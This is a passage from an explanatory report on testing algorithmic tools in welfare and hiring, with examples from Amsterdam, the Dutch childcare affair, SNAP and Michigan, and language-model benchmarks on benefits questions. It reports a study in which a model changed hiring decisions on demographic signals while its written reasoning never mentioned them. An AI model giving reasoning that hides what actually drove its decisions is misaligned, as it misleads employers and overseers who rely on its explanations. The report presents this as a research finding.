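A sample of 1,600 applications is small for judging whether the reversal was real, though journalists and officials both treated it as real. Suppose half the applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to its overall rate in the table. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same ratio would be much stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.01.

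For citizenship, the important comparison is between the reweighted model's gap in the pilot and its gap in testing, which was close to zero. If the pilot had the same mix of applicants as the table, and about 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the gap would have had to change by about 6 points for the change to be significant at the 5% level. Lighthouse Reports describes the pilot gap as substantial, so it may have been that large. On these assumptions, though, a change of 3 or 4 points would be weak evidence about the model, and "inconclusive" seems a fair description of the evidence on bias. The rise in investigations is harder to explain by chance.

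### Why results change in use

One reason to gather evidence from live use is that applicants change. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a tool and the cases it handles in use. Suppose a tool finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. Testers try it on a set where half the people are true cases, and an agency then uses it on a population where 7% are.

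| | Test set | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 56 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 186 |
| Precision | 80% | 23% |

The tool treats each kind of case as before, but most of its flags are now wrong. Something similar probably happened in Amsterdam, where Lighthouse Reports suggests that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have cut flags, but less clearly the new bias. A fall in true cases also doesn't explain why the bias reversed. In the table of Amsterdam's results, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were investigation-worthy. If the two groups had equal shares of wrong flags, each blameless non-Dutch applicant would therefore have faced a higher risk of being flagged. Adding more blameless people to both groups would have made that higher risk visible rather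 than reversing it.

The people acting on the output can also behave differently in live use. In Amsterdam's first trial, experts re-examined flagged applications knowing that nothing would happen to the applicant, whereas in the pilot their findings had consequences. Staff who trust a tool may search a flagged file until they find something, which makes the tool look more precise than it is, while those who distrust it may approve flagged files with little checking. The city trained employees and wrote instructions to guard against too much trust, but a test on stored records can't show whether such measures work. The same problem arises in hiring if recruiters are meant to treat a tool's score as one consideration but read only the top 20 CVs.

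Finally, the system itself changes. A vendor updates its model, a manager moves the cut-off to get through a backlog, or someone rewrites the instructions. Each change can make earlier test results out of date, and with language models even a change that looks trivial can do this.

### Company details in hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied what happens when a hiring prompt becomes more realistic. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompt had little other context, the models recommended interviews at nearly the same rate across groups, as earlier studies had found.

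The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates.

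Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they removed it. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, without ever mentioning race or gender in its reasoning. An employer who finds nothing objectionable in the explanations has therefore learned little about whether the model is biased.

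In models whose internals they could edit, the researchers located the patterns of internal activity that track race and gender and set them to a midpoint between the groups, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. An employer that rents a closed model from a vendor can't do this itself.

These models are old, and the effect may have shrunk. When Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 2026 models on real job postings, the race gaps were all below 2 points, though mostly in the same direction. The two studies used different prompts and CVs, so their results are only roughly comparable. Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include. Their study is still a constructed test, so it can't show how an employer's own tool behaves. But it gives employers a good reason to test with the exact prompt, cut-off and company text they will use, and to retest when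 any of these changes.

### Designing a trial

The safest design is to run the tool silently. It scores real applications as they arrive, but the staff who decide them never see the scores. The agency or employer can then compare the scores with what staff decided and, later, with how the cases turned out. This tests the tool on current applicants at no risk to them. Amsterdam's first trial was similar, but it used applications up to a year old. A silent run can't show how staff will respond to the scores, and it provides outcomes only for the people staff chose to hire or investigate.

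A randomised rollout measures the effect of the tool and the staff together. A computer assigns each application at random to the new process or the old one, and the agency compares the results. Because both processes run at the same time, a recession or a change in benefit rules affects them equally. If using the tool might change how staff handle the other applications, the agency can randomise whole offices instead, but it will then need more cases. Amsterdam could have avoided much of the dispute about its pilot by keeping a random half of the applications under the old screening.

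Neither design shows how many true cases the tool misses unless someone checks people it did not flag. Suppose an agency's tool flags 400 of 1,600 applications. Staff investigate a random 200 of the other 1,200 and find 6 with serious errors. That is 3%, or about 36 missed cases among the 1,200, although the true number could easily be 20 or 60. These random checks should continue after the trial. Otherwise, all new labels will come from people the tool flagged, and the next version will be trained on cases this one selected.

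Monitoring can start with figures that need no labels. If a tool flagged 10% of applications in the trial and then flags 15% of the 300 that arrive in a month, the difference is almost three times its standard error, and someone should find out whether the applicants or the software changed. A log of every new model version, threshold and prompt makes the cause easier to find. Comparing error rates takes longer because the outcomes arrive later. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, just as multiple comparisons do in matched-pair tests, so the agency should decide beforehand how large a change will lead it to investigate and how large a change will lead it to switch the tool off.

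### The objection to experimenting on applicants

People who need welfare can't easily decline to take part in a trial of the system that pays it. In March 2022 the Participation Council told Amsterdam that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also said the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and members of the city council learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch.

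Safeguards may not persuade benefit recipients to accept AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

Agencies can also use a pilot to put off dealing with a known fault. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* is about GeoMatch, an algorithm for deciding where in the Netherlands refugees with residence permits should live. A report had already warned that some variables were clearly related to ethnicity and created a high risk of discrimination, but the pilot went ahead.

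Defenders of trials reply that applicants already face errors under the existing process, and that these errors usually go unmeasured. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' biases only because it was building a model to compare with them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told journalists investigating it that going back to the caseworkers was itself a decision to use a process with its own biases. This argument strongly supports silent running, which adds no risk for applicants. It supports a live pilot only if the tool has already done at least as well as staff in silent running and the agency can stop the pilot quickly.

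The complaint that trials are too small is harder to answer. Suppose a tool would cut the share of applicants wrongly flagged from 15% to 12%. A randomised trial needs about 4,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. It needs about 16,000 to detect a 3-point difference in benefit between two equally large groups. At the pilot's pace, De Koning's extra year would probably have been long enough to detect the overall improvement but not the difference between groups. Agencies can pool results from several cities or run trials for longer, but a small city or employer may never have enough cases.

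More data would not have met Groot Wassink's condition, because no trial can make an agency certain that a tool doesn't discriminate. An agency can instead decide in advance the largest gap it would tolerate, and run a live trial only if it expects enough applicants to detect a gap of that size.

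## The case against justifying decisions by test scores

Suppose a benefits agency's fraud tool has passed every test. The test cases were a random sample of claimants, experts checked the labels, and a live trial found few mistakes, spread evenly across groups. A claimant who has done nothing wrong can still object that the tool flagged her because other people with similar records had broken the rules, not because of anything she did. Some critics hold that the agency owes her reasons, a chance to answer, and a judgement of her own conduct, and that a low error rate does not replace any of these.

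Other critics make the more practical complaint that such tools are less accurate and fair than their developers promise. Better testing could settle much of that complaint, but not the question of what the agency owes the claimant.

### Predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the practical complaint. It defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. In college admissions, a model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades meets the definition. A minimum exam score does not, because people wrote the rule. A model trained to imitate admissions officers doesn't either, because it doesn't predict a future outcome.

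The definition leaves out many tools now in use. A language model that rates CVs against a job advertisement has usually not learned from anyone's later job performance, and Amsterdam's welfare model learned from staff judgements about which claims deserved investigation. Wang and colleagues' criticisms apply most strongly to systems that fit the definition closely, though they don't regard other systems as automatically legitimate. Their hiring example is HireVue, which sells game-based and video assessments. Its models predict measures such as a salesperson's sales or whether a flight attendant stays for a year.

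The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight for close study. Besides HireVue and COMPAS, these included tools that predict child maltreatment, medical risk, loan repayment and suicide. The researchers looked for seven shortcomings in each system and found at least some evidence of all seven in all eight. In 34 of the 56 pairings of system and shortcoming, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because the developer had published little. The researchers chose the eight for their importance and their documentation, so the results can't show how common the shortcomings are among the other 39.

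Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that anyone who wants to use it must justify it first. They argue only that a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers say, and they don't rely on any particular theory of legitimacy.

### Objections that testing could answer

The table lists the seven shortcomings, with examples from Wang and colleagues and the kind of evidence that might answer each one.

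| Shortcoming | Example | Evidence that might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A college offers help to a student who is leaving only to move to another city | A randomised trial of the decision |
| The recorded outcome differs from the real goal | Clients' ratings stand in for a tutor's ability | A check of the labels |
| The data don't match the people affected | HireVue trains custom assessments on people already in the job | A test on real applicants |
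| The outcome is hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did much worse in an outside study than its maker had claimed | An independent test |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates | Separate error rates, though these can't settle which measure should be equal |
| People can't contest the result | A fault distorted some families' child-maltreatment scores without their knowledge | None |
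| People adapt to the tool | Applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement | Repeated tests in live use |

Most of these are objections to poor or missing tests. Developers most easily overlook the first, since even an accurate prediction may point to the wrong remedy. A family can get a high maltreatment score because of poverty or because of abuse. If the cause is poverty, money might help, but an investigation would not. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) similarly argues for studying such systems as interventions instead of concentrating on isolated prediction tasks.

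A test can measure how predictable an outcome is, but someone has to decide how much accuracy is enough. For HireVue's models, the chance of scoring a randomly chosen good performer above a poor one ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, depending on the industry. At 0.68, the model ranks the poor performer higher in about a third of such pairs. An employer may accept that error rate if its interviews do no better, but a good candidate whom the tool rejects has less reason to accept it.

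Vendors can also cite the wrong test. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, criticise the use of general benchmarks, such as standard sets of language tasks, as evidence that a product will work in practice. A good overall score can hide poor performance on minority groups. They also repeat computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Similarly, an error rate that an employer might tolerate in choosing whom to interview would be intolerable in deciding whose benefits to stop. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, so their argument supports testing a hiring tool on hiring.

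### Reasons, hearings and personal conduct

From an error rate of 5%, an agency can estimate how many people it will treat wrongly, but it can't identify them. To find them, it needs to tell people why it made a decision and let them dispute it. A claimant may know that the file records the wrong address or someone else's income. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to contest a result in any of the eight systems. They argue that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation is supposed to save, because staff would have to explain the model and review appeals.

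The demand to judge people on their own conduct is harder to state precisely. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that abolishes its minimum driving age and instead requires applicants to pass both a driving test and a statistical risk assessment. The state expects to license 10% more teenagers and have 15% fewer accidents among them. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so a careful driver from a poor area may fail the assessment. Most people would probably find this unfair even if the forecast were correct.

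Defenders can reply that every rule generalises. A minimum age of 16 excludes careful 15-year-olds, and a degree requirement excludes people who could do the job without one. If judging people individually meant never generalising, it would rule out most selection methods. The objection is more convincing when it concerns what a tool relies on. A driving test measures something the applicant can do and improve, whereas a neighbourhood score mostly reflects where the applicant's parents live. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hardt and Kim, who found that models in many fields are hardly more accurate than simple models based only on people's circumstances. Testers could run the same comparison on a hiring or benefits tool, but the result would not show whether relying on circumstances is acceptable.

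The objection is also stronger for some decisions than for others. Wang and colleagues expect stronger justification from governments than from private firms, and for burdens than for opportunities. They also expect more when the consequences are severe or people have no alternative. All four conditions apply when a benefits agency investigates claimants. A rejected job applicant can usually apply elsewhere, although this helps less if many employers use the same vendor.

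### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as an advance, based on their expected income and hours of care, and the tax authorities settle the amount later. In the 2010s the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many fell into debt and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. An algorithm was only one part of what went wrong, though people often cite the affair as a case of an algorithm ruining lives.

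Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model, which the tax authorities adopted in 2013. The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it. It scored every application and every change to an existing one, according to *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (2022), a preliminary study by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Netherlands' human rights institute. An official then reviewed the applications with high scores, but could not see what had produced the scores.

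Parents could also come under scrutiny without the model. Simple rules picked out unusually large payments, or two applications for the same child. Staff also investigated fraud by hand, including through a programme aimed at childminding agencies. Whatever prompted the scrutiny, under the law as the authorities applied it, they had to reclaim the full amount owed. They refused affordable repayment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature could lead to a demand for a large sum, and that the authorities consistently refused to tell parents what they had done wrong. The fraud operation also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave officials a reason to pursue weak cases.

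Testers could have discovered the discrimination before launch by running matched pairs that differed only in citizenship, or by comparing selection rates by origin. The human rights institute later compared those rates. In 2014, the model was eight times as likely to select people of foreign descent as people of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). Averaged over all forms of supervision, the ratio was at most two, so an overall figure would have hidden most of the gap. To find out how many of the selected parents had made no mistake, testers would have had to check a random sample carefully.

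No test set would have revealed how harsh the recovery rules were. Even if the model had flagged only applications with real mistakes, and had found them equally often in every group, a parent who had paid part of the childcare bill late would still have faced a ruinous demand without an explanation. Wang and colleagues write on their project website that the algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, which gives it too much of the blame. Amnesty International is more careful and does not attribute all the harm to the discriminatory practices it describes.

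### Profiling or random checks

The affair helped prompt the Dutch government to set up a state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). The commission's report, *Principes voor profilering* (2026), treats profiling as a moral and political choice that officials have wrongly presented as a technical one. It recommends that the government stop its current data-driven profiling and instead check people at random or check everyone. If the government continues anyway, the commission wants it to prove that its systems do not discriminate.

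Random checks are easy to explain and do not single out any group, but they can burden far more honest people. Suppose 4% of claims contain a serious error and a fifth of a tool's flags are correct. To find 200 errors, an agency using the tool has to investigate 1,000 people, 800 of them blameless. With random checks it would have to investigate about 5,000, 4,800 of them blameless. The commission replies that evidence of such gains is often missing. Rotterdam's model, for example, was only 50% better than random selection, so random checks would have needed only one and a half times as many investigations to find as much.

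The Dutch guidance *Voorkom discriminatie door risicoprofilering* is less absolute. It advises officials to use risk profiling only when there is no other way, and to choose random checks if they doubt that profiling works. Under this rule, a poor test result is enough to reject a tool, but officials would still need to show that there is no other way before using a tool that tested well.

For hiring, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which an employer sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the applicants who meet it. An employer who does this at least admits that nobody can reliably rank those applicants, but still needs evidence that the minimum standard is related to the job.

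### Comparing tools with people

The strongest reply to the critics is that an agency or employer that gives up a tool must decide some other way. Recruiters and caseworkers are also inconsistent and biased, and they often give poor reasons for their decisions. Kline, Rose and Walters found racial bias at large US employers in a field experiment. The Dutch affair also supports the reply, since staff ran its fraud investigations by hand. An evaluation should therefore compare a tool with the process it would replace, ideally on the same cases.

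The comparisons that Wang and colleagues cite come from child protection and criminal justice, not from hiring or benefits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child maltreatment to help decide which families to investigate. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than those made before it was introduced. Its scores would have led to investigations at rates that differed by 20% between Black and white children. The researchers found no evidence for the tool's creators' claim that it was reducing such disparities. An agency would also need to know which process was better at finding children in danger, which the gap doesn't show.

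Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no more accurately or fairly than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available. These results reflect poorly on COMPAS, but they don't show that people do better, and the participants were not judges deciding real cases. The formula's performance does suggest that an agency should try a short formula that claimants can understand before it buys a complex model.

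According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's welfare model beat caseworkers in internal tests but was barely better in its pilot. These results undermine the common assumption that a tool must be an improvement because people are biased, but they give no general reason to prefer either people or tools.

### Scale, appeal and responsibility

Critics answer that a tool and a group of caseworkers can have the same error rate and still do different amounts of harm. Suppose each caseworker wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, independently of the others. Someone with a valid claim who applies to two different caseworkers has a 1% chance of being refused by both. A tool with the same error rate will refuse the same people every time, unless their details change. Real caseworkers share some prejudices, so the difference is usually smaller than this. A repeated error is also easier to detect, and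 correcting one model is quicker than retraining hundreds of staff, but the error will be corrected only if someone is looking for it.

Appeals depend on someone being able to explain the decision. Caseworkers may not describe their own thinking accurately, but a claimant can dispute the reasons they give. In the childcare affair, the official handling a case could not see why it had received a high score, and so could not have passed the reasons on. A simpler model would remove that obstacle if the agency also agreed to share the reasons.

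Responsibility becomes unclear when a vendor chooses what to predict and an official merely acts on the score. Wang and colleagues argue that governments that buy such tools often hand policy decisions to the developer without realising it. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not solve this. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary choices between models systematically determined applicants' outcomes, but it cautions that this rules out only one kind of harm. It cites research by Green showing that human oversight requirements have repeatedly helped to legitimise systems whose underlying faults remained.

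Wang and colleagues would require developers and the organisations that use their tools to answer 27 questions before deployment, instead of leaving outsiders to prove harm afterwards. This seems right for decisions that impose burdens, because the agency has data that the people affected lack. The human rights institute published its figures on the Dutch risk model in September 2022, about three years after the tax authorities had stopped using it.

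## Does the law supply right answers for benefits decisions?

There are no set rules for which of 200 applicants an employer ought to hire, so testers of hiring tools have to rely on ratings and other proxies. For benefits, the law sets who qualifies and for how much, so a tester who knows a family's circumstances can work out the correct award and check the tool's answer against it. But agencies have to establish the facts about a household before they can apply the rules, and some also try to predict which claimants are committing fraud.

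### One household, several right answers

In a simplified example of a food benefit, people who live together and usually buy and cook food together count as one household. A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most $1,000 plus $500 for each member. It then receives $250 for each member, minus 30% of its income above $200.

Ana earns $2,000 a month and lives with her two children. The limit for three people is $2,500, so they qualify:

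award = 3 × $250 − 0.30 × ($2,000 − $200) = $750 − $540 = $210

Anyone who applies these rules to these facts should calculate an award of $210. But Ana's brother sleeps in the spare room and earns $1,400 a month. If he shares the family's meals, the household has four members and its income of $3,400 exceeds the $3,000 limit, so it gets nothing. If he buys and cooks his own food, the award is still $210. If he shared their meals but had no job, the award would rise to $460.

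The arithmetic is clear, but the award depends on who eats with whom. No payslip shows that, so a caseworker has to decide whether to believe Ana. A test case that simply states the size of the household leaves out that decision, which is the hard part. Even when the facts are agreed, a word like "usually" requires judgement if the brother joins them four evenings a week.

The rules help even less in predicting fraud. They define fraud, but whether someone committed it depends on what that person knew and intended. A fraud model's labels come from past investigations and have the same faults that Rotterdam's model had.

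### SNAP Quality Control

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly called food stamps), the largest US food-assistance programme, has a system for checking both the facts and the rules. State agencies run SNAP, but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits, so it requires states to measure their own mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the procedure. Each month, a state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP. Its auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and gather new information, then work out what each household should have received.

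A difference counts as an error only if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. If Ana should get $210 and the state pays $250, the auditors record no payment error. If it pays $300, the $90 counts. The headline figure is a share of money, not of households:

payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ dollars issued

The national error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. It was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). The rate counts a caseworker's typing error in the same way as a lie, so it doesn't measure fraud, though people often think it does. USDA (2025) described the previous year's 10.93% as "not a measure of program fraud".

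Quality Control has several strengths as a model for an AI test set. Its cases are real, current and randomly sampled, with published weights. Its labels come from a fresh investigation, so a mistake in the original decision isn't automatically treated as the right answer. Few of the test sets described so far have all of these features.

The sample's main gap is that it contains only households that receive benefits, so a family that the state wrongly turned away cannot appear in it. States check a separate sample of denials and terminations, but the results don't enter the payment error rate. The public version of the data also leaves out households that the auditors found ineligible, so a tool that called everyone eligible would make no eligibility errors on it.

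The labels also include facts that the original caseworker never had. If a recipient didn't mention a second job, the auditor may discover it, but a tool that reads the case file can't. Chohlas-Wood's simulation estimates how much this could matter. In it, a language model checks files before the state pays and flags 80% of the errors visible in them, then staff review the flags and correct most of the real errors. Error rates would fall below 6% in 19 of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) that are at or above that level. The number is 14 under a narrower assumption about which errors are visible, and all 27 under a broader one. The simulation didn't run an actual model, so it doesn't measure how well AI reads case files, but it does suggest that the AI's value depends heavily on whether the relevant facts are in the file.

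### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, MiDAS, decide that claimants had committed fraud. The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). A fuller review then covered fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The table shows its results, taken from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by SBAM, a Michigan business association.

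| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

The 85% figure is a better guide to the computer's own findings than the better-known 93%, which came from a partial review. The lower reversal rate for investigators, 44%, may mean that they caught some of the computer's mistakes, or that they received different cases. Either way, a rate that high gives little reason to rely on human involvement as a safeguard.

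Incorrect facts seem to have caused much of the damage. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the reversals concerned quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. If someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits, averaging gives $500 for every week, including the weeks of unemployment. An honest claimant then appears to have hidden a job. As with the UK's Universal Credit calculation, a test set built on the same figures would have repeated the mistake.

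The review covered only fraud accusations, so it shows how often they were wrong but not how much fraud the system missed. Overturning a fraud finding also doesn't prove that the agency had paid the person the right amount, since an honest mistake can cause an overpayment too. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

### Tests of language models

Recent tests of language models on benefits questions differ most in the source of their correct answers. *PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) takes them from a calculator made by PolicyEngine, an organisation that turns tax and benefit law into software. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) relies on SNAP Quality Control auditors. *Public Benefits Bench* (Vals AI, 2026) uses lists of what a good answer should contain, which policy experts validated.

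| Test | Source of the answers | Cases | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghenis | PolicyEngine's calculator | 100 invented households, 14 results for each | Within 10% of the calculator: Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.3%; Claude Opus 4.6, 70.8%; GPT-5.2, 62.1% |
| Gosciak and colleagues | At least two auditors for each question | 770 invented questions about SNAP in California, of which the experiment used 89 | A chatbot from the company Nava: 85% on multiple choice, 76% in free text |
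| Vals AI | About seven expert criteria for each question, marked by a language model | 230 invented questions about common SNAP problems | October 2026: Claude Opus 5, 76.9%; Claude Fable 5.1, 74.9%; Wonder Full, 73.8% |

None of these tests uses a real claimant's file, and none has a model decide a claim.

A calculator gives consistent answers, but they are right only if its programmers read the law correctly. In its documentation for *PolicyBench*, PolicyEngine describes its calculator's answers as reference outputs, "not administrative truth". *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites an audit of benefits eligibility calculators for potential errors. When Ghenis gave the models access to PolicyEngine's calculator, all of them scored 100%, but the scoring program took the calculator's result directly, so the test mostly compared the calculator's output with itself. The invented households also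 had incomes of up to $500,000, and a model can guess that a family with that income gets no SNAP benefits without knowing anything about the program. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 was within 10% on 80% of the answers but missed SNAP entirely. The newer version of PolicyBench samples its households from survey data, which should make the mix more realistic.

The auditors' questions are closer to real casework. Gosciak and colleagues chose topics by how often they cause errors in the Quality Control data, had GPT-4 draft questions, and asked auditors to select and correct them. The questions therefore represent states' mistakes in paying people, but not their mistakes in turning people away. The questions are also hard enough that caseworkers at charities, who help people apply but don't decide claims, got only 49% right on their own. With suggestions that were 96–100% accurate, they got 76% right,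 and a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. A tool's score therefore poorly predicts its users' accuracy.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models are not yet reliable on SNAP, but its scores probably understate the best models' performance. In a check against human experts, the grading model failed 15 of the 82 criteria that the experts had passed. At that rate, a model whose every answer satisfied the experts would score only about 82%, not far above Claude Opus 5's 76.9%. The check was too small to use for correcting the scores, but it is a good reason not to take 76.9% to mean that the model is wrong about a quarter of the time.

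#### Finding the rules and asking for the facts

SNAP rules differ between states, so a model has to find the right ones before it can apply them. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, by Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, includes a question about whether someone who has lost their job but has savings can get SNAP. If they have $10,000 in the bank, the expected answer is no in Texas and yes in California. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put a similar question to about 45 models and found large improvements over time, though a single question is weak evidence about benefits in general. An older study, the Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on SNAP and Medicaid policies in seven states. The chatbots' results were mixed, and their wrong answers often sounded confident. The models were better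 at turning policy into code when the rules were simple and the instructions detailed.

Asking for missing facts may be harder than looking up rules. In Vals AI's test, another language model plays the claimant. Letting the tested models question this claimant raised their average score from 28.2% to 52.7%, while web search alone raised it to 32.7%. That would suggest that missing facts lowered scores far more than missing rules did, but in the June 2026 version of the test each change added only about seven points, so the size of the effect seems to depend on details of the test. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested models that had to ask for the information they needed to judge eligibility for several overlapping benefits. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 35.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. A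 simulated claimant is easier to interview than a real one, who may have forgotten how many hours they worked last month or be afraid to mention a lodger.

### Wrongful denials and wrongful payments

A household wrongly denied benefits may go without food while it appeals, or may give up. A wrongful payment costs public money, some of which the agency can recover. Recovery can be ruinous, as it was for Dutch parents in the childcare benefits affair, but for a family with no savings a wrongful denial is usually worse. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. Suppose two tools each decide 1,000 applications, 700 of them from eligible households, and every household that gets paid receives the same amount.

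| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households denied | 80 of 700 | 20 of 700 |
| Ineligible households paid | 20 of 300 | 80 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Payment error rate | 3.1% | 10.5% |

Tool A denies four times as many eligible households, but its payment error rate is much lower because denied households receive no payment to check. Under H.R. 1, a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of their SNAP benefits from October 2027. A state choosing between these tools on cost would choose Tool A.

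Attempts to reduce one kind of error, wrongful rejection or wrongful approval, can increase the other. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who work for Aethis, a maker of software that applies rules with nested exceptions, tested models on such rules, for example "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". The test used an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. A revised prompt cut these to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Anyone who considers a wrongful rejection at least seven times as bad as a wrongful approval should still prefer the revised prompt, because it added fewer than seven wrongful approvals for each wrongful rejection it avoided. A month later, the model available under the same name made almost none of the original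 errors, which is a good reason to repeat such tests.

Vals AI acknowledged a similar problem in the June version of its test, which did not weight questions by their stakes. Failing to give an office's opening hours could therefore lower a model's score as much as misleading someone about their eligibility. Testers should at least report wrongful denials and wrongful payments separately. The agency should decide how to weigh one kind of error against the other before it sees the scores.

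### Evidence that would settle the question

An agency could measure how far the law supplies right answers by having several auditors decide the same claims. It would draw a random sample of applications, including denied ones, and keep each file as it stood on the day of the decision. Two auditors would separately interview each household and record the facts. After they settled any differences, two other auditors would separately apply the rules to the agreed facts.

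If the auditors applying the rules nearly always reach the same award, the law supplies an answer key for that task. If the auditors establishing the facts disagree about household membership in 10% of cases, a tool's 5% error rate on that point means very little. The agency could then run the tool once on the agreed facts and once on the original file. A tool that does well only on the agreed facts can apply the law but isn't ready to decide claims. Chohlas-Wood lists similar requirements for testing AI on SNAP files: many case documents, the state's written policy and independent assessments of which cases contain errors.

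For fraud, the agency would also need to check cases at random, as with other selective labels. It should count a case as fraud only after the claimant has had a real chance to contest the finding. The lack of an appeal is not enough to confirm fraud, since nobody had appealed the findings that Michigan overturned in its larger review.

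## Can differences be measured when groups are small or unrecorded?

Even with sound labels, an agency can't tell whether its tool treats groups differently unless it knows who belongs to each group and each group has enough members. Employers run into both problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 bias audits of hiring tools that companies had published under a New York City law. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most applicants. Many audits also gave no impact ratio for the smallest racial groups.

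### How uncertain an impact ratio is

Suppose a hiring tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. The impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths threshold. If the tool had selected three fewer people from the smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.74, and with three more it would have been 0.86. The employer knows exactly what happened to these 1,100 people, but to estimate how the tool will treat future applicants, the employer has to consider them a sample and allow for chance.

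Let p be the selection rate among m people in the most selected group, and q the rate among n people in the other group. The logarithm of their ratio is a difference, ln(q/p) = ln q − ln p, and differences are easier to work with. The slope of ln q is 1/q, so a small error in q changes ln q by about that error divided by q. Since the standard error of q is √(q(1 − q)/n), the standard error of ln q is about √((1 − q)/(nq)). The same reasoning applies to p. If the errors in the two groups are independent, their squares add:

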